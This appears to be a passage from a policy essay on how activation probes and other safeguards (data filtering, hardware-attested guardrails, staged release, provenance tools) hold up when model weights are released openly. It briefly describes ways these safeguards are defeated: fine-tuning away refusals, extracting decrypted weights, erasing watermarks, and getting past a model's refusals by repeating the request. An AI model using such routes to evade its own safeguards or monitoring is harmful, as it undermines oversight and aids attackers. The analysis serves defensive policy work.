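A hospital's security staff and a criminal might both ask a model to find weaknesses in the hospital's network. Their requests may look identical, so a probe alone couldn't tell them apart, but a service could allow such requests from customers it has vetted, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5.1. If the developer had instead removed knowledge of network weaknesses from the model, the security staff would get no more help than the criminal.

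Cybersecurity is especially difficult because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. To repair a flaw in a program, a model has to recognise it, which is also the first step in exploiting it. Casper and colleagues list separating offensive hacking from defence as an unsolved problem for filtering. Bengio and colleagues note that strong coding ability is commercially valuable, which gives developers a reason not to weaken it.

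Some of biology may be easier to separate, since few people need to know how to make a pathogen more dangerous, but suppressing it still makes models worse at neighbouring subjects. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, suppression increased the error on medical questions by 4.09, on biology questions by 0.59 and on general questions by 0.16. Document filtering alone accounted for 0.44 of the 0.59 increase on biology questions.

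A developer could train two versions of a model and give the one with dual-use knowledge only to trusted users, but anyone who leaked its weights would undo the protection. Refusal training avoids the choice between including and excluding that knowledge, because the model can answer some requests and refuse others. If refusal training were hard to remove, it could provide much of a probe's protection on a private computer. At present, attackers can remove it more easily than they can add the missing knowledge to a filtered model.

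### Locking the weights to approved software

A developer that doesn't publish its weights has another option, which relies on a trusted execution environment. This is a protected part of a computer whose contents the computer's owner can't read or change. A company that wants to install its closed model at a customer's site could use one to make the probe compulsory:

1. The customer's computer loads the serving software, including the probe, into the protected environment.
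2. The hardware calculates a hash of the software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code, and signs it with a key built into the hardware.
3. The developer's server checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved software.
4. If they match, the server sends the key that decrypts the weights, and the model can run inside the protected environment.

The approved software could stop an answer whenever the probe's score reached the threshold, so the customer could neither leave out the probe nor ignore its alarms. This would help with the on-premises installations where Google or another developer has to trust the customer. Changing the threshold would change the approved software, so the developer would need to keep a way to deliver updates.

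The idea, which Casper and colleagues call hardware locking, has serious practical limits. They note that it requires specialised secure hardware, which smaller developers may be unable to afford. The lock also fails if someone extracts the decrypted weights even once, because the copies will run on ordinary computers without the probe.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttestLLM*, built a related lock for models on phones and other small devices. To protect manufacturers, it prevents a device from running any model except the approved one. They adjust the approved model slightly so that each layer's activations contain a hidden code when it processes certain secret inputs. While the model runs, the device's protected environment copies a few randomly chosen layers, feeds them the secret inputs and checks for the code. If the code is missing, the device resets.

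An attacker who has replaced t of a model's M layers escapes a check of k layers with probability

C(M − t, k) / C(M, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 32 layers, 4 of them replaced and 4 checked at a time, the attacker escapes one check 57% of the time but ten checks in a row only 0.4% of the time. Such checks could detect a customer who fine-tunes the approved model to remove its refusals.

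However, the system assumes that the attacker can't break into the protected environment and that the device's operating system is trustworthy. It also controls only the device, so a copy of the approved model's weights would still run on any computer without the lock.

### Proving that a guardrail ran

A hosting company that runs safeguards willingly may want to prove it to its customers, and attestation can provide evidence.

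Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a system for developers of AI agents who want to keep their own instructions secret. Its guardrail is a separate program that checks requests and answers. It works as follows:

1. The developer publishes the source code of a program that contains the guardrail and controls everything that enters or leaves the agent.
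2. A protected environment loads the program and records its hash, m. The developer then adds the private agent, which m doesn't cover.
3. A user sends a request, x. The program runs the agent, applies the guardrail and produces a response, r.
4. The program calculates a second hash, d = Hash(x, r). The hardware platform signs a document that contains both m and d.
5. The user checks the signature, calculates the hash of the published program to see whether it equals m, and calculates the hash of the request and response to see whether it equals d.

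A matching m shows that the published program ran, and a matching d shows that the proof belongs to this exchange. Jin and colleagues tested the checks by altering the guardrail's code 10 times, the signed document 100 times and the response 100 times, and the checks detected every change.

Running the system on Amazon's secure hardware made the guardrail and the agent 25% to 38% slower. For one set of chat prompts, the average time for both rose from about 2.5 to 3.4 seconds, and signing added a tenth of a second. Renting the server cost about $140 a month instead of $8, or 18.5 times as much, because the secure version needed far more memory, but a business could easily afford that.

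The same system would be harder to build for a probe. Jin and colleagues' protected environment contained only the controlling program, which called both the agent's language model and the guardrail's model over the internet. The proof therefore shows which services the program contacted, but users have to trust that those services did what they were supposed to do. A probe needs the model's activations, so the model would have to run in a protected environment that included the GPUs. The measured overhead is a poor guide to the overhead of that setup.

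The proof also doesn't show that the guardrail works well. The content-safety guardrail Jin and colleagues used caught only 54% of unsafe examples, and 41% of its alarms were false. A dishonest developer could study the public guardrail and design an agent that gets past it. The agent might also exploit a flaw in the controlling program to skip the check. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the system as proof of safety.

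Jin and colleagues designed the system to protect users from a dishonest developer, and the user decides whether to ask for proof. This creates a further difficulty when the aim is to stop malicious users, because someone who wants help with a cyberattack has no reason to ask whether the host is running a probe. An auditor or the model's developer would have to check on behalf of everyone else, and would need evidence that the host isn't also running an unmonitored service. An auditor could also inspect a secret probe and publish only its hash, so that the host could prove it was using that probe without revealing the coefficients to attackers.

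These safeguards cannot constrain a model that anyone may download. The weights are files that an ordinary computer can run without checking for a signature. Attestation could help a customer or regulator choose between hosts of Beam, but a person with a private copy does not have to provide any proof. A developer could encrypt its future models and release keys only to attested software, but those models would no longer be open-weight in the usual sense.

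### Staged release and tracing copies

A developer can also delay the release of the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes opening models in stages, with wider access only after tests show that the risks are manageable. During a hosted stage, the developer can run a probe, see how people try to misuse the model and correct its refusal training or its data before publishing the weights.

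In split deployment, users run some of the model's layers and the developer keeps the rest on its own server. The developer could put a probe on the layers it keeps, but the user's computer has to exchange data with the server for every token, which slows the answers. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden part of a model, and that nobody knows how large the hidden part has to be to prevent this.

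Provenance tools help people identify copies of a model after its release. A developer can put a watermark in the weights, or investigators can compare two sets of weights to see whether one model descends from the other. A website that hosts models might use these tools to find altered copies of a model it has banned. But the tools don't reveal what users ask the model, and they do nothing about a copy that stays on a private computer.

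Tracing is also unreliable. According to Casper and colleagues, quantisation, fine-tuning and merging with another model can make watermarks undetectable. Mapping how the models on a site as large as Hugging Face are related would take millions of comparisons with current methods.

Developers have published little about using these safeguards. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded language models from 2025. The developers of six models mentioned selecting training data for safety, and only the developers of gpt-oss reported tests of malicious fine-tuning. None of the developers mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or provenance tools, although they may have used some of these without saying so.

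### How the options compare with a probe

The table shows what happens to each safeguard when an operator leaves out everything it can, when someone fine-tunes the model, and when the operator is actively hostile.

| Safeguard | Survives omission? | Survives fine-tuning? | Stops a hostile operator? | Judges each request? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | No | Often, but needs testing and perhaps a new threshold | No | Yes |
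| Data filtering, with or without suppression | Yes | Until someone trains the model on enough relevant data | Raises the cost, but the operator can supply the missing information | No |
| Tamper-resistant refusal training | Yes | Only light fine-tuning | No | Yes |
| Attested guardrail | No, but a checker can notice that the proof is missing | The proof does, but a probe may no longer fit the model | No | Yes |
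| Encrypted weights that require a probe | Yes | The developer decides whether the software allows it | Yes, until someone extracts the weights | Yes |
| Staged release | Only while the developer hosts the model | Only while the developer hosts the model | Not after release | Yes, if the hosted service uses a probe |
| Provenance tools | Yes, if the mark is in the weights | Often not | No | No |

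Encrypting the weights is the closest a developer can come to making an unwilling operator run a probe, but it doesn't help with a model that anyone can download. For those models, the best option is to filter the training data, especially when the dangerous knowledge is specialised, hard to find elsewhere and of little use to most people. Filtering therefore works better for knowledge about pathogens than for knowledge about hacking.

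A developer could therefore filter the biology data used to train a model but leave its cybersecurity knowledge intact, while hosts used probes to look for cyberattacks. If someone downloaded the model, it would still lack the filtered biology knowledge, but they could use its full ability to find software flaws without probes checking for misuse.

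## What the limits of probes mean for releasing weights

A developer might judge a model acceptable because it can't give much dangerous help, or because probes and classifiers would stop most people from getting that help. Publishing the weights removes the probes and classifiers but doesn't change what the model can do. If the judgement depended on those safeguards, the developer needs new evidence before releasing the weights.

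### Safety claims that depend on hosting

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all relied on such safeguards in 2025. Bengio and colleagues report in their November 2025 update that the three companies could not rule out through testing that new models would help people make biological weapons. They therefore added stronger controls, including real-time monitoring. Their case for offering the models depended partly on those controls, which a downloaded copy would lack.

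Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also show this dependence. They share the same weights, but Anthropic offers the public only the version with stricter safeguards, so its judgement applies to the weights and the service together.

The more a probe contributes to a hosted service's safety, the less a developer can learn from the service's record about the risk of releasing the weights. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a hosted model and have no alternative. If the probe stops 90% of them, 100 succeed. Now suppose the developer publishes the weights and people behave as in the earlier example, where 600 never use a monitored host and three-quarters of those caught move elsewhere. The same probe then stops 90 people and 910 succeed, about nine times as many. With a probe that stops 99%, the number who succeed rises from 10 to 901, a 90-fold increase.

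Testing the exact weights the developer plans to publish isn't enough either, because other people will change them. Toh and Jain argue that an evaluation of the original model doesn't apply to its derivatives. They cite research in which a LoRA adapter removed the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. Few users need the skill to do this themselves because, as Tse and colleagues point out, one professional team can strip a model's safeguards and upload the result for everyone else.

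### Testing a model without its safeguards

The alternative is to test what a capable attacker could get from the weights. A thorough test has four steps:

1. The developer switches off probes, filters and every other safeguard outside the model.
2. It fine-tunes a copy to comply with harmful requests.
3. It trains the copy further on the dangerous subject and gives it useful tools, such as web search.
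4. It compares the result with a fixed danger threshold and with models that people can already download.

OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025, using a method that Wallace and colleagues called malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they used reinforcement learning to train the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable systems.

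The fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already placed below its "High" danger level in both fields. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models, but it didn't advance the frontier much. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. The argument doesn't require anyone to run a probe, so it still applies after someone downloads the weights.

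Relying on tampering tests requires the researchers to have attacked the model about as well as a real adversary would. Tse and colleagues write that ordinary tests give only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour, while tampering tests give a tighter upper bound. The second claim is too strong, because an attacker with better data, more computing power or a newer method could get more from the model than the testers did. A developer should therefore leave a margin between the worst result it finds and the level it considers unacceptable.

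Better tools built around a model can also make it more dangerous after release, even if its weights don't change. OpenAI's 2025 result is evidence about gpt-oss with the tools and training methods of that time. A hosting company can repeat such tests and tighten its safeguards, but the developer of an open model can only warn people.

### What developers did for releases in 2026

Thinking Machines Lab used a similar approach for its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. According to its *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company ran its own tests and gave four outside organisations early access. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI tested the models' help with weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage.

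Thinking Machines also fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests. These versions gave no more help with weapons or cyberattacks than existing open models did. The company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk.

This evidence is weaker than OpenAI's in one respect, because Thinking Machines describes only training Inkling to comply, which reveals knowledge the model already has. OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to become better at the dangerous tasks. Thinking Machines' conclusion also depends on comparing Inkling with other open models, so it doesn't show that Inkling is harmless. The company acknowledges that it will need a different approach as its models come closer to the frontier.

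Z.ai, a Chinese developer, released GLM-5.3 in stages because it could be used for both attack and defence. Tse and colleagues report that vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.ai then widened access and offered the model through its API. It published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.ai employees helped write this account, which doesn't include the results of those evaluations.

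Good behaviour during the hosted stages could be partly due to any monitoring Z.ai did. A developer that wants to use a hosted period as evidence for releasing weights has to count the attempts its safeguards blocked as well as the harm that got through.

### What frameworks and laws require

Tse and colleagues recommend a stricter capability limit for an open model than for a hosted one. Their framework, which Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026, divides models into three zones. A developer may publish the weights of a green-zone model if the risk remains acceptable after malicious fine-tuning. The developer suspends the release of a red-zone model.

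Probes matter most in the yellow zone. Under the companion framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, developers of hosted models manage yellow-zone risks by checking customers' identities, restricting inputs and outputs, and overseeing deployment. A developer who releases the weights loses all of these controls, so Tse and colleagues recommend staged or restricted access instead of a full release. The same standards could therefore allow a developer to offer a model on a monitored service but not for download.

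DeepSeek adopted a similar distinction in December 2026. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that the company assesses downloadable models separately from its own website and API, and tests candidates for open release without service-level safeguards. It compares each model with others in several areas, including cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, manipulation and loss of control:

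- If the model is weaker than the strongest open model, DeepSeek can release the weights.
- If it matches or exceeds the strongest open model, the release requires further analysis, mitigation and approval.
- If it reaches the highest tier, which covers the global frontier, DeepSeek must document a sufficient safety margin below its red lines.

Comparisons with existing models make it easier to approve releases that add little risk. But the standard loosens whenever another developer publishes a stronger model, so DeepSeek can then release a model that would have needed special approval a month earlier. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up even if each release looks acceptable. If each of ten releases were 5% more dangerous than the best open model before it, the tenth would be 63% more dangerous than the model that preceded the first. Fixed red lines can limit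 this increase, as long as developers don't move them.

Bengio and colleagues' 2026 report is a scientific review and doesn't make specific policy recommendations, but it says developers shouldn't release open models without evaluating the risks. It also says that the usual tests for closed models need additions when applied to open ones, because attackers can remove the safeguards. The report notes that nobody has settled who is responsible when someone modifies an open model and causes harm.

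The European Union's AI Act is binding and covers some open models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. Tse and colleagues explain that developers of such models must evaluate them, test them adversarially, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, even if the licence is open. They attribute these duties to the EU's Code of Practice, but Özcan and colleagues describe the Code as a voluntary guide to complying with the Act.

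The Code acknowledges that developers can't easily monitor open models after release. According to Özcan and colleagues, the Code encourages safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to people who build on the model. Someone who modifies a model can also take on a developer's duties if the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on medical notes probably wouldn't change it that much, but a company that trains one to carry out cyberattacks might.

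The United States had no enforceable rules specifically for open-weight models when Özcan and colleagues surveyed the law in July 2025. A year later, according to Amodei (2026) in *Our position on open-weights models*, some officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open models. Such a ban might affect a bank or a hospital, but it would hardly deter a criminal with a private copy. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers publish a model's weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints.

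China's 2023 rules for generative AI services apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues found that the rules focus more on content, intellectual property and users' rights than on the special risks of advanced models. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for both encouraging open source and keeping AI secure and controllable. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that the government hasn't yet decided how to balance these goals.

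### How far open models trail closed ones

The gap between open and closed models affects both the danger of releasing a model and the value of withholding it. The most recent estimate, from October 16, 2026, is in *Open-weight models* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The group found that GLM-5.3, the best open model in cybersecurity, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

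Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the gap in July. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks against computer networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Date of estimate | What the researchers compared | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 29, 2026 | Overall capability, average since January | 4 months | Epoch AI |
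| July 2026 | Short cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 months | AISI |
| July 2026 | Simulated network attacks, GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| October 16, 2026 | Overall cybersecurity score, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

The October figure doesn't show that the gap has grown since July, because the two organisations used different tests. AISI found a narrower gap than in its own 2025 tests, in which open models trailed by 6 to 10 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier.

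Open models can be only a few months behind closed ones and still be much less capable. AISI saw some of its biggest jumps in cyber capability in April 2026, with the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and doesn't predict when open models will match them. The Decoder reported that in a joint British and American evaluation, Kimi K3, a later Chinese open model, did better than GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks.

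The safeguards built into these open models did little to make up for the lack of probes. The Decoder reports Kimi K3 helped with exploit development and offensive operations without resistance. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's short tasks, but the testers got past these refusals by repeating the request a few times.

### Whether to withhold the strongest weights

Toh and Jain would keep the weights of the most capable models from the public. They propose three tiers of access. Each system would go in the strictest tier indicated by its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, or its intended use and safety record. Only vetted organisations could use systems in the strictest tier, through services that check identities, log requests and can revoke access. Simple models for education would remain open.

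They argue that losing control of a model matters more as models become more capable. Being unable to monitor a model or correct a mistake hardly matters when the model can do little harm, but it matters a great deal when the model can help with a serious attack.

Such a limit works poorly if only some developers observe it. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can publish the weights of a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) points out that most of the capable open models are Chinese, and argues that the United States should develop safer ones rather than leave open models to China. If only American developers observed the limit, users could still get the same dangerous abilities from developers elsewhere.

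How much this objection matters depends on how far the model is ahead of open ones. Keeping weights private gives defenders time if the model is well ahead of every open one, but withholding a model that only matches GLM-5.3 protects very little and deprives researchers and honest users of an alternative. A capability limit therefore makes most sense at the frontier, where developers also have the strongest commercial reasons to keep their weights private.

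People can support closed frontier models without opposing open weights in general. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the company has never advocated a ban on open weights and calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. It is harder to settle who should decide which capabilities are dangerous, since Anthropic and other closed developers would gain commercially from a low limit.

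### Whether critics must show added risk

Supporters of openness argue that critics should show what a release adds to existing risks. According to Toh and Jain, a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights. The report recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor risks and act if they grew.

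Open weights have substantial benefits. They let companies keep sensitive data on their own computers, adapt models to neglected languages and avoid dependence on a few suppliers. Thinking Machines argues that without strong open models, expertise in training and deployment could become concentrated in a few laboratories. Defenders can also modify an open model and use it to look for weaknesses in their own networks.

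Research on probes depends heavily on open weights. Duan, Tsatsos, Cao and colleagues, and Shire and Kim all needed access to activations to study how model updates affect probes. If every developer had kept its weights private, outsiders would know much less about when probes fail.

Evidence of harm is harder to demand for open models, because the most convincing evidence would come after release, when the weights can't be recalled. Özcan and colleagues argue that the absence of a catastrophe so far doesn't show that open models are safe. Worst-case tests are a reasonable compromise because they can provide evidence before release. They put the burden on the developer, who has the model and can run the tests, instead of requiring critics to predict exactly how someone will misuse it.

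It is also uncertain whether openness helps defence more than attack, and the answer depends partly on how quickly people can update their software. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks after Mozilla had published the fixes but before users received them. The researchers did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. A defender could use the same ability to decide which fix is most urgent, but the attacker benefits until users install it.

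Restricted access can preserve many of the benefits of open weights without a public download. A developer can give vetted researchers access to activations, or let security teams fine-tune a hosted model. But users would still depend on the developer. Researchers would need its permission to study the model, and hosted access wouldn't help a hospital that needs to keep its data on its own servers.

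### Duties for hosts and other large operators

A government could leave the weights open and regulate the businesses that distribute or run them. Sites such as Hugging Face can remove models modified for harmful purposes, but they don't see the requests people send to downloaded copies. Companies that run models for customers process those customers' requests, so a law could require them to check identities and monitor use.

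Attackers can still use a private copy of the model or a host in another country, and small hosts may struggle with the cost. Distribution sites can't rely on licence terms either. Tse and colleagues cite research showing that modified versions don't reliably keep the original's use restrictions.

These duties would still affect people who can't run a large model themselves, and companies that want to serve customers legally. They make the most sense for large hosts, which have more users and can spread the cost of monitoring over more requests. A small company running a model only for its own staff poses a different risk and may not need the same controls.

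A rule should be based on how well a host's monitoring works. If it only required hosts to run the developer's probe, a host could comply with a probe that no longer works on its fine-tuned model. An inspector could ask for detection and false-positive rates on the current model and check that somebody responds to alarms. Hosts could then use a text classifier or another method if it worked better.

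### What probes on closed models still achieve

A probe on a closed model remains useful while open models are less capable. On the October estimate, a malicious user who avoids monitored services would have to use a model whose cyber abilities are about six or seven months behind the frontier. AISI describes this gap as time for defenders to prepare. Defenders can use the newest closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can get similar help from a model without a probe.

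Once a comparable open model appears, a probe on the closed model no longer keeps people from getting the older abilities, but a probe on the next closed model can still restrict access to whatever that model adds. This works only if closed developers stay ahead and defenders use the time. For example, a six-month delay does little for an organisation that takes a year to update its systems.

The probe also stops people who don't switch, although more of the people it catches will probably leave once a comparable open model appears. Users have little financial reason to stay. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimates that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Some people will stay anyway because they don't know about the alternatives, lack the skill to set them up or already have a closed model built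 into their work. Others may move to a host that runs an open model with its own probe.

As the protection declines, false alarms become harder to justify. If every downloadable model can answer a certain kind of security question, blocking such questions on a closed service may mostly inconvenience honest users. The developer could relax the probe's threshold for those questions and keep the stricter one for abilities that open models still lack.

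Alarms on closed services can also help people who work on open models. Tse and colleagues suggest studying abuse of comparable closed services to infer how people might misuse downloaded models. If a closed developer sees customers trying a new attack on hospital networks, it could warn hospitals and the hosts of open models. The warning would be incomplete, since attackers with private copies may behave differently from those who use a monitored service.
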